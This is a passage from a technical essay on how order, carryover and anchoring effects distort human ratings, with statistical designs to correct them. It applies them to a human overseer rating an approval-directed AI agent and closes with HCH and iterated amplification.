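A difference of −2 could come from any of these terms, or from several that partly cancel. A low correlation between the two sets of ratings doesn't identify the cause either. Drift can also occur when the correlation is high, because shifting every rating by the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

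### A design that can separate them

Two rounds of ratings are too few to tell these processes apart. A better design has Hugh rate the same set of test items at the start and end of one day, at the start of the next day, and again at the start of a day four months later. He rates other items during the first day and none during the four months. The order is random each time, so that carryover doesn't consistently favour one occasion. Each process should then leave a different pattern in his average rating of the test items:

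| Process | During day 1 | Overnight | Over four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Changes | Changes back | No further change |
| Learning | Changes | The change remains | The change remains or slowly fades |
| Drift | Little change | Little change | Changes |
| Noise | No consistent direction | No consistent direction | No consistent direction |

If Hugh kept rating during the four months, he would also keep learning, and the last column would no longer separate learning from drift. Forgetting is a similar but smaller problem, because if Hugh partly forgot a standard, he could seem to have changed his view.

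Memory is the main weakness of this design. Hugh may remember on the second morning what he said the day before and repeat it to be consistent, which would make a temporary change look permanent. Using different items on each occasion, drawn at random from one pool, avoids this but makes the comparison less precise. If noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and ratings of different items have a standard deviation of 2 points, then using the same 50 items both times gives a standard error of 1 × √(2/50) = 0.2 points for the change in his average. With 50 new items each time, it is 2 × √(2/50) = 0.4 points, so the test could easily miss a shift of half a point.

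This design can show that Hugh's views drifted, but not why. To find out whether using an AI system changes what people approve of, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use it for several months and others to go without it. Both groups would then rate the same items. Because both would have experienced the same news and the same season, a consistent difference between them would come from the system. The result would again be an average over people, not a measure of Hugh's own response.

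## Separating carryover from stable preference in one series of ratings

Researchers usually have a single list of items in the order Hugh judged them, with his rating of each, rather than four rounds of ratings spread over four months. Every rating mixes his impression of the item with carryover from earlier items and ratings. Researchers can try to separate the two with a statistical model of carryover, but they need either repeated items or an assumption that they can't test with the ratings alone.

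### Two explanations of the same ratings

Mozer, Link and Pashler tackled this problem in *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments*, the 2011 paper with the alternating rater from Section 2. By "decontamination" they mean removing the effects of recent judgements from a series of ratings. They model each rating as a weighted sum of the present impression, past impressions and past ratings. A simple version that looks back one step, without random error, is

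Rₙ = α*m*ₙ + β*m*ₙ₋₁ + γRₙ₋₁ + *c*.

Here *m*ₙ is the impression of the present item, *c* is a constant, and α, β and γ are weights. If β and γ are both 0, there is no carryover. The alternating rater has α = β = 1, γ = −1 and *c* = 0, so its second rating is 2 + 8 − 7 = 3.

Someone who sees only this rater's answers can explain them in at least two ways:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
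|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Impression if β = 1 and γ = −1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Impression if β = γ = 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Both rows of impressions reproduce the ratings exactly but imply different preferences. With carryover, items 1 and 4 are equally good and item 3 is better than item 2. Without it, item 4 is better than item 1, and items 2 and 3 are equal.

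If each item appears only once, we see its rating after only one sequence of earlier items. A function A(*x*) can then assign each item its observed rating, so a fixed evaluator fits the list perfectly. Countless evaluators with carryover fit it perfectly too, so a more complicated model wouldn't separate carryover from stable preference. Collecting more ratings from people who saw the same items in the same order doesn't help either, because each item still follows the same earlier items.

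Now suppose items 1 and 4 were the same film, and items 3 and 6 were another. A noiseless fixed evaluator can't give one film both a 7 and a 9. Let *e* be the error in the first rating, and assume that each error is φ times the one before. The film's impression must be the same both times, so

7 − *e* = 9 − φ³*e*, and 3 − φ²*e* = 5 − φ⁵*e*.

These rearrange to *e*(φ³ − 1) = 2 and φ²*e*(φ³ − 1) = 2, so φ² must be 1. If φ were 1, the left sides would be 0, so φ and *e* are both −1. The impressions must then be 8, 2, 4, 8, 6 and 4. If only one film had recurred, φ could have taken many values.

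This result depends on the assumption that errors pass from one rating to the next in a fixed proportion, with no random variation. If Hugh's ratings vary at random by a point in either direction, he could give the same film a 7 and a 9 without any carryover. More repetitions in varied contexts would help separate carryover from random variation, unless Hugh remembers his earlier ratings.

A long series can present items in random order instead of repeating them. Successive impressions should then be unrelated on average, so a consistent link between successive ratings suggests carryover. With only six ratings, such a link could easily be due to chance.

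### The iterated algorithm

Mozer, Link and Pashler propose an algorithm whose only input is the sequence of items and their ratings. It starts with each item's mean rating as an estimate of its impression. It holds these estimates fixed while finding the carryover weights that best predict the ratings, then holds the weights fixed while finding the impressions that best explain the ratings. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

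A simpler version with one weight, φ, illustrates this. Suppose film A appears as items 1 and 4 of the alternating series, film B as item 2, film C as items 3 and 6, and film D as item 5.

| | φ | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratings | – | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Round 1 | −0.33 | 8.64 | 2.19 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Round 2 | −0.65 | 8.28 | 1.91 | 4.12 | 5.73 |
| Round 3 | −0.90 | 8.06 | 1.95 | 4.05 | 5.94 |
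| Correct values | −1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The means for films A and C are correct from the start because each film received one rating that was a point too low and one that was a point too high. This lets the algorithm detect some carryover, which it then uses to correct its estimates for films B and D. If no film had recurred, each mean would have been a single rating. The means would have fitted the ratings perfectly without any carryover, so the algorithm would have changed nothing.

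Even with recurring items, the full equation has no unique solution. If we double every impression and halve α and β, the predicted ratings stay the same. They also stay the same if we add 3 to every impression and subtract 3(α + β) from *c*. The ratings can therefore show how far apart the impressions are relative to one another, but not their level or how widely they spread. (The stripped-down version avoids this by setting α to 1 and leaving out *c*.)

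The starting point resolves this by tying the impressions to the mean ratings. This assumes that the contexts that raised an item's rating roughly cancel those that lowered it, which they won't if a mediocre film always follows a masterpiece. The algorithm also penalises large changes, which tends to keep its solutions close to the starting point, so it will correct too little if carryover is large.

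### How much error the corrections remove

The dot-gap task from Section 3 has correct answers, so it can show how much a correction helps. In their 2010 paper, Mozer and colleagues used the known gaps to train models to estimate the correct rating from the ratings people gave. Removing sequence effects alone reduced the error by only about 5%. The reduction was about 20% when the models also corrected bias, such as rating every gap too long, and compression, the tendency to squeeze ratings into the middle of the scale.

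So most of the improvement came from correcting how people used the scale in general, and a fixed evaluator can have the same faults. Correcting them also requires known answers, because without them the impressions can be shifted and stretched freely. Nobody has known answers for Hugh's approval.

The 2011 unsupervised algorithm doesn't need correct answers, and it reduced the error on the dot gaps by roughly 10% when there were few ratings per item. Until there were about four rounds of ratings, collecting one more round helped more than running the algorithm. We would expect something similar from simple averaging. If errors are independent, going from *k* rounds to *k* + 1 multiplies the typical error of the mean by √(*k*/(*k* + 1)). The second round then reduces the error by 29%, the third by 18%, the fourth by 13%, and the fifth by 11%, so the fifth round helps about as much as the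 algorithm.

The algorithm is therefore most useful when another round would be expensive or impossible. When every round repeats the same order, averaging the rounds doesn't remove carryover, but the algorithm has few changes of context to learn from.

Mozer, Link and Pashler also tested the algorithm on ratings of films from their posters and ratings of the morality of actions, and report significant improvements in both. These tasks are closer to approval, but nobody knows the correct ratings, so any measure of improvement has to be indirect. For example, corrected ratings of one item might agree better across contexts or predict new ratings better. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since a method that gave every film a 5 would produce perfect agreement.

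### Placing each item among those already seen

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, propose a rater who doesn't start from an impression on a fixed scale. The rater finds each new item's place among the items seen so far, and the score depends on that place. If the *t*-th item ranks *r*-th from the bottom of those *t* items, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 is

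*y* = *r*/(*t* + 1),

plus random error. The first item always gets about ½, however good it is, because there is nothing to compare it with. This is a sensible way to score. If every order is equally likely, the formula gives the best guess, in terms of expected squared error, at where the item will rank in the whole set.

Suppose five circles appear in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, where 1 is the smallest. Without random error, their scores are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33. The last circle is bigger than the first but gets a lower score. Wang and Pananjady's correction turns each score back into a place in the ranking and inserts the circle there. For the fifth circle, 0.33 × 6 is 2, so it goes second from the bottom, above the first circle. Doing this for each circle in turn produces the correct ranking.

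They also proved that this problem affects any rule in which the score depends only on how many items have appeared and the new item's place among them, with a higher place getting a higher score. With four or more items, some order will make the rule rank a pair wrongly. The proof assumes that the rule never does this and reaches a contradiction. In the order 1, 3, 4, 2, where 4 is the best item, the last item is better than the first, so second from the bottom of four must score more than the first item. In the order 4, 1, 2, 3, the last item is worse than the first, so third from the bottom must score less than the first item. The first item scores the same in both orders, so third from the bottom would score less than second, which the rule doesn't allow.

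Wang and Pananjady tested the idea on online workers, who saw circles one at a time. The workers judged which tenth of the set each circle belonged to, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest, and couldn't go back. Workers who had first seen five small circles gave five large ones an average score of 8.99, while workers who had already seen the same five large circles gave them 6.78. In another experiment, 50 workers saw circles in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was bigger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had not given it a higher score.

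If scores follow the formula with an error of at most δ and the items are rated in random order, the corrected ranking misplaces items by an average of at most a constant times δ, as a fraction of the list's length. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If a long list is ranked by raw scores instead, the first item's expected misplacement stays above a fixed fraction of the list's length even when the random error is tiny.

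Real workers followed the formula only partly. Under the formula, those who saw the five large circles twice would have given them an average rating of 5.5 each time, because the same five circles made up the whole set. Their averages were 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second, so they still had some absolute idea of what counts as large. Wang and Pananjady allow for this by acting as if the rater had already seen *n*₀ other items, which changes the denominator to *n*₀ + *t* + 1. A larger *n*₀ means a smaller correction.

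The algorithm's accuracy depends on the choice of *n*₀. In an experiment where 240 workers saw five circles in every possible order, raw scores ranked the circles well, and the algorithm overcorrected, especially with a small *n*₀. With ten circles and an *n*₀ of 5 or 10, the algorithm did better than the raw scores. Wang and Pananjady suggest estimating *n*₀ from a task where the true order is known, or choosing the value at which two raters of the same series agree most. They recommend using the corrected ranking alongside the raw scores to pick out cases for a second look.

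No circle recurred in the series 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the correction is right. A fixed evaluator who thought the first circle bigger than the last would explain the scores just as well. We can choose between the two explanations only by relying on the formula, and all the evidence for it comes from other series. An approval-directed agent would also need more than a ranking, because the sizes of Hugh's ratings can change what it does, as in the bridge example in Section 1.

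### Whether there is a stable preference to recover

Mozer, Link and Pashler's model assumes that Hugh already has an impression when he gives a rating. According to research on constructed preferences, however, people often have no definite preference until someone asks them to decide. They then form one from whatever is available, including their earlier answers.

The best-known evidence comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Those with numbers in the top fifth would pay up to $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.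 The arbitrary number affected how much the students would pay, but they still ranked similar products sensibly.

Another experiment used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After hearing it for 30 seconds, 132 participants stated the smallest payment for which they would listen to it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10¢ and others one of 50¢. The 10¢ group asked for an average of 40¢ and the 50¢ group for 60¢. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, in similar ratios, and the gap between the groups didn't narrow significantly over nine trials.

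The first anchor also influenced answers more than later ones did. In an experiment with three different noises, some participants considered payments of 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢ in that order, and others in reverse. By the third noise both groups had seen the same three numbers. Those who had started at 10¢ asked for 45¢ on average, even though they had just considered 90¢, while those who had started at 90¢ and just considered 10¢ asked for 63¢. Ariely and colleagues argue that the first answer "imprints" a level, and that people then try to be consistent with it.

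This kind of carryover is very hard to find in one series of ratings. After the 50¢ anchor, a participant asks for about the same amount each time the same noise recurs, and for more when the noise is longer. An algorithm that looks for conflicts between repeated ratings will find hardly any, so it will treat the anchored level as the participant's stable preference. Recurring items reveal carryover that changes during the series, but an effect shared by all items looks the same as a difference in the person's level, like the shift in *c* that left every predicted rating unchanged.

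An anchor can change which of two experiences people choose. In the final experiment, which involved no prices, participants chose between an unpleasant drink and various lengths of noise, after a hypothetical question that mentioned either one minute or three. Those who had heard "one minute" preferred the noise to the drink for up to 82 seconds on average, and those who had heard "three minutes" for up to 162 seconds. In the pricing experiments, the anchor may have changed only how participants turned annoyance into money. When the anchors were random digits, they affected prices but had no significant effect on how participants ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus.

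*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same researchers, questions whether people always know if a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant. If they don't, even the difference between approval and disapproval could depend on history.

### Replications and replies

Others have found much weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the product experiment with students in a laboratory. (WTP and WTA stand for willingness to pay and willingness to accept.) In their first experiment, 79 people stated the lowest price at which they would sell each of six goods. The correlations between the random number and the price averaged about 0.01 (ranging from −0.108 to 0.207), compared with about 0.39 (ranging from 0.319 to 0.516) in the original experiment. Fudenberg and colleagues also found no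 anchoring when people priced simple lotteries.

The first experiment doesn't rule out a small effect. For all six goods, people with numbers in the top fifth asked for more on average than those in the bottom fifth, though the same people priced all six, so the six results are not independent. A second experiment asked people how much they would pay, as the original had, and again found no significant effect. Two of its six printed correlations match the first experiment's exactly, probably through a copying error. One of the two is slightly negative, even though the average price for that good, an organiser, rose from $3.25 in the bottom fifth to $4.81 in the top fifth. The laboratory setting and some of the goods also differed from the original.

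Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and found a more modest effect, according to a summary by the Nottingham School of Economics. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, replied that the replication was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one. The difference between the groups was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original, but the 95% interval reached 0.64. Nearly half of the prices were 10¢ or less, which made it hard to detect even a large percentage change.

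The wider literature suggests that arbitrary numbers affect valuations less than the 2003 results implied. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The Robustness of Anchoring Effects on Preferential Judgments*, note that anchoring has replicated well for factual questions but inconsistently for product valuations. A meta-analysis of 53 valuation studies, summarised by Maniadis, found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. *50 Years of Anchoring*, which covers 2,603 effects from many kinds of task, found a large average difference of 0.82 standard deviations between high and low anchors, but the published version reports that random numbers have weaker effects, or none. It also links incentives to weaker effects, whereas the analysis of 53 studies found that financial incentives made no clear difference.

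If irrelevant digits have little influence, people probably do have some settled idea of what a keyboard is worth to them. The influence on Hugh could be larger, though, because he will see real proposals or a colleague's ratings before rating an action, and the analysis of 53 studies found larger effects for anchors that were not random. If the first proposal of the day sets the level for the whole session, Hugh's later ratings can still show which proposals he prefers. But an agent with a fixed approval threshold needs to know whether an 8 from him would have been a 6 on a day that began with a better proposal, and the ratings can't show that.

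## Counterbalancing, random order and fresh raters

Researchers can't tell from one session's ratings what Hugh would have said on a different sort of day, but they can choose what the session contains. They can vary the order of the items, leave pauses between them, or ask each person about only one. Each design estimates something slightly different, and in all of them the rater's judgement still has a history.

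### Averaging over two orders

Counterbalancing means showing the items in several planned orders, so that each item appears equally often in each position. With two items, half the raters see A first and half see B first. Suppose both items are worth 6 to everyone, but seeing A first raises the rating of B by 1 point, while seeing B first does not change the rating of A.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
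|---|---|---|
| A first | 6 | 7 |
| B first | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 6.5 |

The averages make B look half a point better, although no rater would prefer it without the carryover. More raters wouldn't remove the bias.

To get the general rule, write *a* and *b* for the ratings the items get when they come first, *c*_B for the carryover from A onto B, and *c*_A for the carryover from B onto A. A then averages *a* + *c*_A/2 and B averages *b* + *c*_B/2, so the measured difference is

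(*b* − *a*) + (*c*_B − *c*_A)/2.

The bias is half the difference between the two carryovers. In the example it is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5.

An effect does cancel if it changes the second rating by the same amount whichever item comes second. If tired raters take half a point off whatever comes second, both items' averages fall by a quarter of a point and the difference between them stays the same. *Chapter 12 Crossover trials*, from an online textbook, gives the example of a headache drug trial in which the weather changes between the two periods. Researchers couldn't separate the effect of the drugs from that of the weather if every patient took drug A first, but they can if some patients take drug B first.

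Carryover between items usually doesn't cancel in this way. When each rating moves towards the other item, the better item loses points and the worse one gains them, so *c*_A and *c*_B have opposite signs and the bias is larger than if only one rating had moved. In the moral dilemmas in Section 3, Push and Switch were 2.3 points apart when each came first, and coming second lowered Push by 0.3 and raised Switch by 1.0. Averaging over positions therefore gives a gap of 2.3 + (−0.3 − 1.0)/2 = 1.65. This is approximate because the Switch figures pool people who saw Push with people who saw Drop. The design can't show whether 1.65 is less accurate than 2.3, because that depends on whether comparing the two cases distorts people's judgement or improves it.

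### Random order, Latin squares and Williams designs

With more than two items, the simplest approach is to give each rater a different random order. In the notation of Section 2, the mean rating of item *x* then estimates its history-averaged approval,

H(*x*) = Σ *p*(*h*) A(*h*, *x*), summed over histories *h*,

where *p*(*h*) is the probability that the design produces history *h*. This is a real improvement on a fixed order. If each of Mathur's fifteen translation raters had seen a different order, the part of the carryover that varies between orders would have behaved like noise and shrunk with the number of raters.

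The average over random orders still depends on which items are in the study. Suppose each rating moves a fifth of the way towards the item just before it. An item's mean rating over all orders then moves a fifth of the way towards the mean of the whole set. An action worth 6 would get 5.6 in a set that averages 4, but 6.4 in a set that averages 8. An action worth 6.5 would get only 6.0 in the first set, which is lower than the worse action gets in the second. Two perfectly randomised studies could therefore give different values of H for the same action, because they used different histories.

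A small study may by chance put one item early much more often than another. A Latin square prevents this by using as many orders as there are items and putting each item in each position once. A Williams design also makes every item immediately follow every other item equally often.

| | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| Rater 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
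| Rater 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| Rater 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In the simple square, B immediately follows A for three of the four raters, and C and D never do. If A raises whatever follows it by 1 point, B gains 0.75 on average and C and D gain nothing. In the Williams design, B, C and D each follow A once, so each gains 0.25. This makes comparisons among B, C and D fair, but all three still have a 0.25-point advantage over A, which can't follow itself.

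The Williams design also needs few orders. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the design uses only ten of them. With an odd number of items, the standard construction needs twice as many orders as items. However, the design balances only which item comes immediately before each item. In the table, A comes two places before B and D but never two places before C, and the effects in the dot-gap experiments reached back two or three trials. The design also makes each adjacent pair occur equally often without making the effects equal. If A raises B's rating by 1 and lowers C's by 1, both shifts remain in the averages.

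Because these designs spread the orders over several people, they estimate a group's average approval, not Hugh's.

### Pauses between items

Drug researchers face the same problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes two treatments in turn. They usually address it with a washout, a period without treatment in which the first drug leaves the body. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (2026), which covers trials on single patients, recommends removing carryover through the trial's design where possible, because that is simpler than modelling it. The length of the washout can be based on the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it.

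Nobody knows how quickly a judgement's effect on later ones fades, or whether it fades with time. If a carryover of 1 point halved every twenty seconds, a minute's pause would reduce it to an eighth of a point. But the anchored rater from Section 2 moves halfway towards its last rating however long ago it gave that rating, so a pause of any length would have no effect. A pause therefore helps only if time, rather than further judgements, removes the carryover.

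Chen and colleagues found weaker dependence between cases that were further apart in time, so spacing cases out probably helps somewhat, but a minute may not be enough. Link, Kos and colleagues (2011), in *Past Experience Influences Judgment of Pain*, found that sequence effects persisted with sixty seconds between trials. A painful stimulus can leave the body more sensitive as well as change the standard of comparison, so the effect might fade faster for written answers. Pauses also make the task longer, and a minute between pairs would have added 14 minutes to the 25-minute questionnaires that Gienapp and colleagues used.

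Where a real washout is impractical, researchers sometimes continue treatment and ignore the measurements taken soon after each switch. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* warns that this "analytic washout" requires untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts. A rating study could do something similar by putting three filler items before each item of interest and ignoring their ratings. Like the warm-up items in Section 2, the fillers would bring anchored raters' ratings closer together. But the fillers are also a history, so the final rating measures approval after those particular items.

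### One item per fresh rater

The most thorough way to prevent carryover is to use fresh raters, who each judge only one item, so that no earlier item in the study can affect the rating. This design needs many more people.

Suppose raters differ in how generous they are, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each rating also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If N people rate both items, each person's generosity affects both ratings equally and drops out of the difference. Only the noise remains, and the variance of the average difference is

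(1² + 1²)/N = 2/N.

If N/2 people rate A and another N/2 rate B, generosity no longer drops out. The variance is

(1.5² + 1²)/(N/2) + (1.5² + 1²)/(N/2) = 13/N.

Separate groups therefore need 13/2 = 6.5 times as many people for the same precision. To get a standard error of 0.2 points, researchers need 50 people who rate both items or 325 who rate one each. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that in medical trials, using each patient twice halves the number needed, and the smaller variation within a patient reduces it further. Here, using each person twice reduces the number by a factor of 2, and the smaller variation within a person reduces it by a further factor of 3.25.

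Whether the extra people are worth paying for depends on the size of the carryover. Let *β* be the bias that counterbalancing leaves in the difference. The expected squared error is 2/N + *β*² for people who rate both items and 13/N for fresh raters, so with the same number of people, fresh raters do better when

*β* > √(11/N).

With 50 people, *β* would have to exceed about 0.47, and the half-point bias in the two-order example is barely above that. With 1,100 people, a bias of 0.1 is enough, because random error is small and most of the remaining error comes from carryover. Small studies should therefore usually ask each person about both items, while a large one can ask each person about only one.

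Using fresh raters increases the number of people needed even more in a large labelling project. Gienapp and colleagues had five workers read each of 1,352 pairs of answers, so 420 people did 6,760 readings. With a fresh rater for each reading, they would have needed 6,760 people, each of whom would have had to learn the task first. At the study's rate of $13.20 an hour, each reading cost about 37 cents. If learning the task took five minutes, it would add $1.10 per person, three times the cost of the reading. Asking a fresh rater to compare a pair at least avoids the factor of 6.5, because the same person judges both answers. But the rater still has to read one answer first, and the comparison doesn't give a rating for either.

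A fresh rater also has a state, that of a novice who doesn't yet know what a good or bad item looks like in this study and has no settled way of using the scale. The comparing rater from Section 2 gives its first item 5.5 whatever it is, so a study that used a fresh one for every rating would find every action equally good. Real people already have some idea of what counts as large or wrong, so they would not do this badly, but they may still use the middle of the scale until they have seen more items.

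Researchers could teach each new rater the scale by showing them a very good action and a very bad one before the action they want rated. Each rater then has the same short history, but the researchers chose it, and a different pair of examples could produce different ratings. Hugh can be a fresh rater only once, so other people would have to rate the other items.

### Testing for carryover before choosing the analysis

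Every counterbalanced study contains a small study with fresh raters, because no earlier item can influence each person's first rating. A researcher might therefore test for carryover, then use all the ratings if the test finds none and compare only the first ratings if it finds some. The statistician James Grizzle proposed this two-stage procedure for drug trials in 1965, and it became standard advice, but in 1989 Peter Freeman showed that it gives misleading results.

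The test itself is reasonable because each patient receives both treatments, so the total of a patient's two results should depend on the order only if the carryovers differ. In the two-order example, people who see A first give the items a total of 13, and people who see B first give a total of 12. The difference of 1 is *c*_B − *c*_A, which is twice the bias.

This test often misses carryover because totals vary a great deal between people. With the spread and noise assumed above and 25 people in each order, the difference between the groups' average totals has a standard error of about 0.94. At the 10% significance level that statisticians usually used for this test, it would detect the carryover only about 28% of the time, so a null result is only weak evidence that there is no carryover.

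A false alarm does more damage. *Testing Times* (Senn, 2020) describes a simulation of 1,000 trials, each with 24 patients, in which the treatments were equally good and there was no carryover. Tests at the 5% level should have found a false difference in about 50 trials. Used alone, the analysis of the full data found 50 and the analysis of the first results found 53, while the two-stage procedure found 91.

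Senn traces this to patients who would do well or badly on any treatment. If one group happens to contain more of either kind, its totals differ from the other group's, which looks like carryover. The researcher then discards the second results and compares the first ones, which contain the same chance difference. In the simulation, the test for carryover was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the comparison of first results was significant too. The difference would not have affected the comparison within patients, because a patient who does badly on everything does badly in both periods. The procedure therefore dropped the within-patient comparison when the comparison of first results was most likely to be wrong.

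The same would happen with raters. Under the assumptions above, two ratings by one person correlate at about 0.69, close to the 0.7 used in Senn's simulation. If the people who see A first are unusually generous, their high totals suggest carryover, and their generous first ratings then make A look better than B.

The advice persists despite the criticism. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that the procedure was still in use more than thirty years after Freeman's paper. *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology* (2025) still asks researchers to report how they confirmed the absence of unequal carryover, and notes that unequal carryover may require discarding data from the second period.

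Senn, in *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence against carryover, but researchers studying judgements can't say what an adequate washout would be. *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design* recommends adding a third period that repeats one of the treatments, which makes it possible to estimate carryover. Repeating a treatment is harder with raters than in a drug trial, because a rater who sees the same action again may just repeat the earlier answer.

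A rating study can choose its main analysis before anyone sees the data and report the average rating for each item in each position. Readers can then see that B averaged 7 after A and 6 when it came first, even if 25 people per group are too few to be sure the difference is real.

### The assumption behind conjoint surveys

Some researchers assume that carryover is absent and then test that assumption. In a conjoint survey, each person makes a series of choices between profiles, such as political candidates, whose features vary at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), set out the assumptions that let researchers estimate each feature's effect from all the choices together. One is that a person would make the same choice between two profiles whatever profiles they had seen in earlier tasks, which makes the respondent a fixed evaluator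 under this assumption.

The simplest check compares the effect of a feature in the first task with its effect in later ones. If being a veteran makes a candidate 5 percentage points more likely to win the first choice and 12 points more likely to win the fifth, something about the earlier tasks has changed how people choose. The cause could be carryover or fatigue. Section 5 covers fatigue, which conjoint researchers treat as a separate assumption.

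Comparing only the later tasks with each other is much less informative. Everyone has seen a random set of profiles before both the fourth and fifth tasks, so contrast with the previous profile could strongly affect individual choices in both tasks and still have the same average effect in each.

A more direct check is to test whether the previous profiles help to predict the present choice. The survey software drew those profiles at random, so researchers can draw thousands of alternative sets in the same way and measure how well each set predicts the choices people actually made. If the real profiles predict better than 99% of the alternatives, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test works for a sample of any size, but a small sample will still miss a small effect.

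If the assumption fails, the survey is still useful, because the earlier profiles were random and so don't favour veterans over other candidates in the present task. The estimate is then an average over the histories the survey produced. It describes people partway through a series of such choices, whose history differs from that of a voter who sees two names on a ballot.

### Whether a reversal means indifference

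When people or models choose whichever option comes first, a researcher who averages over both orders records a tie. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that for language models a tie is usually the right result. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and required the answer "A" or "B". Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option had that letter. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. They conclude that the model has learnt to express indifference by always picking "A" when it isn't allowed to say that it is indifferent.

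Their broader evidence is that averaging over both orders made many models' other choices much easier to predict from a single scale of preferences. This is weaker support than it looks, because averaging also removes a simple bias towards the letter A, which should improve predictions whether or not that bias is related to indifference.

The car example has a similar gap. Let *u* be how much more a person likes *x* than *y*, and let *k* be the pull of the first position. They choose *x* when it comes first if *u* + *k* is positive, and when it comes second if *u* − *k* is positive. Swapping the order therefore reverses their choice whenever *u* lies between −*k* and *k*. Someone with a weak preference in that range gives the same pair of answers as someone who is exactly indifferent (*u* = 0), so averaging their answers gives a tie for both.

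When people must choose between two nearly equal options, an order effect plausibly reflects indifference. Most of the questions in the study by Gienapp and colleagues allowed a neutral answer, but crowd workers tended to avoid it. On 30 pairs that the crowd had found hard to decide, expert judges gave the neutral answer more often than the workers had. Some of the workers' stated preferences may therefore have been ties, and position could easily have decided which option they chose.

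This explanation doesn't account for the larger effects in earlier sections. The participants who judged Switch could have chosen the midpoint of the scale, yet order still affected their ratings. Those effects also came from an earlier item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues studied the order of two options within one question. A model that answers each question in a new conversation has no earlier items that could affect its answer.

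A small bonus would help to show whether a rater is indifferent. If Hugh picks whichever of two plans comes first, researchers could make one plan slightly better, say $50 cheaper, and ask again in both orders. If he was exactly indifferent and position only broke the tie, he should now choose the cheaper plan both times. If he still picks whichever comes first, either position affects his choice more than $50 does, or he can't compare the plans precisely enough for $50 to matter. An agent that recorded his answers as a tie would then be free to choose the more expensive plan, even though Hugh would rather save the money.

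## The fixed human in HCH and iterated amplification

Hugh can be a fresh rater only once, but Christiano's HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") uses a fresh Hugh for every question. Hugh receives a question and a machine that answers any other question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano proposed this as a precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, which the phrase "upon reflection" had left vague. V(*a*) could then be HCH's answer to "How good is action *a*?"

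### One equation, possibly many solutions

Write H(*q*, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question *q* when he has access to machine M. HCH is a machine that satisfies

HCH(*q*) = H(*q*, HCH) for every question *q*.

Suppose Hugh has to multiply 351 by 5,019. He can ask copies of himself for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, and add their answers (1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019) to get 1,761,669.

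HCH appears on both sides of the equation, so there may be more than one solution. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats the answer he gets, the equation becomes HCH(*q*) = HCH(*q*), which any machine satisfies. A more worrying solution is a machine that always gives the same answer, where that answer is so persuasive that Hugh repeats it whatever he was asked. Christiano conceded that the definition allows a class of solutions unless every chain of questions ends, and that ruling out a bad one would take work.

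The solution is unique if Hugh only asks questions that are smaller than the one he received, by some measure that can't keep shrinking forever. He answers the smallest questions alone, which fixes their answers. These determine the answers to slightly larger questions, and so on up the tree. Giving each question a limited budget of further calls also guarantees a unique solution, because a copy can pass on only part of its own budget.

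### Training a model to approximate HCH

Nobody can build an endless tree of Hughs, so iterated amplification trains a model to approximate one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), give Hugh the improved model, and repeat. If the imitation is perfect, round *k* produces

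Mₖ(*q*) = H(*q*, Mₖ₋₁).

If the original model is useless, the first round produces a model of Hugh working alone. The second produces a model of Hugh with helpers who each work alone, and round *k* corresponds to a tree with *k* levels. If another round would leave the model unchanged, then M(*q*) = H(*q*, M), which is the equation for HCH.

In Christiano's plan, developers would supplement imitation by inspecting the model's reasoning and training it on approval, according to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views.

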